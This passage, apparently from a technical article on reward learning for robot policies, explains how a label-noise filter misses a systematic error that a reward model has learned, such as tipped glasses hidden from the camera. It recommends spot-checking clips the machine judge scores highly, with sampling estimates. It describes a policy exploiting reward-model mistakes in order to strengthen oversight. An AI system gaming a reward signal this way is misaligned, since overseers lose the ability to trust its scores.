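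ROVED's filter has the same limit. It relies on the tendency of neural networks to fit correct labels before they memorise incorrect ones, which works when the incorrect labels follow no pattern. But a network can learn "hidden glasses are fine" as easily as any other regularity. Once the reward model has learned it, there is almost no disagreement between the reward model and the lightweight network, so the program keeps the answer instead of sending the pair to the more expensive judge. The two layers that adapt the lightweight network may still correct the mistake if other pairs reveal it, but the filter does not check for it.

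Some human labels should therefore go to cases where the machine judge is confident, especially clips of the trained policy that it scores highly. A few labels can be enough to detect a common fault. If a policy exploits a mistake in half of its clips, the chance that none of five randomly chosen clips shows it is about 3%. Rarer faults take more labels to detect. If a person checks 30 random clips and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad clips could still be as high as 10%.

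Such a check works only if the person can see what the machine missed. A person watching through the same camera may also miss the tipped glass, and would need a second view or a force sensor reading to catch it.
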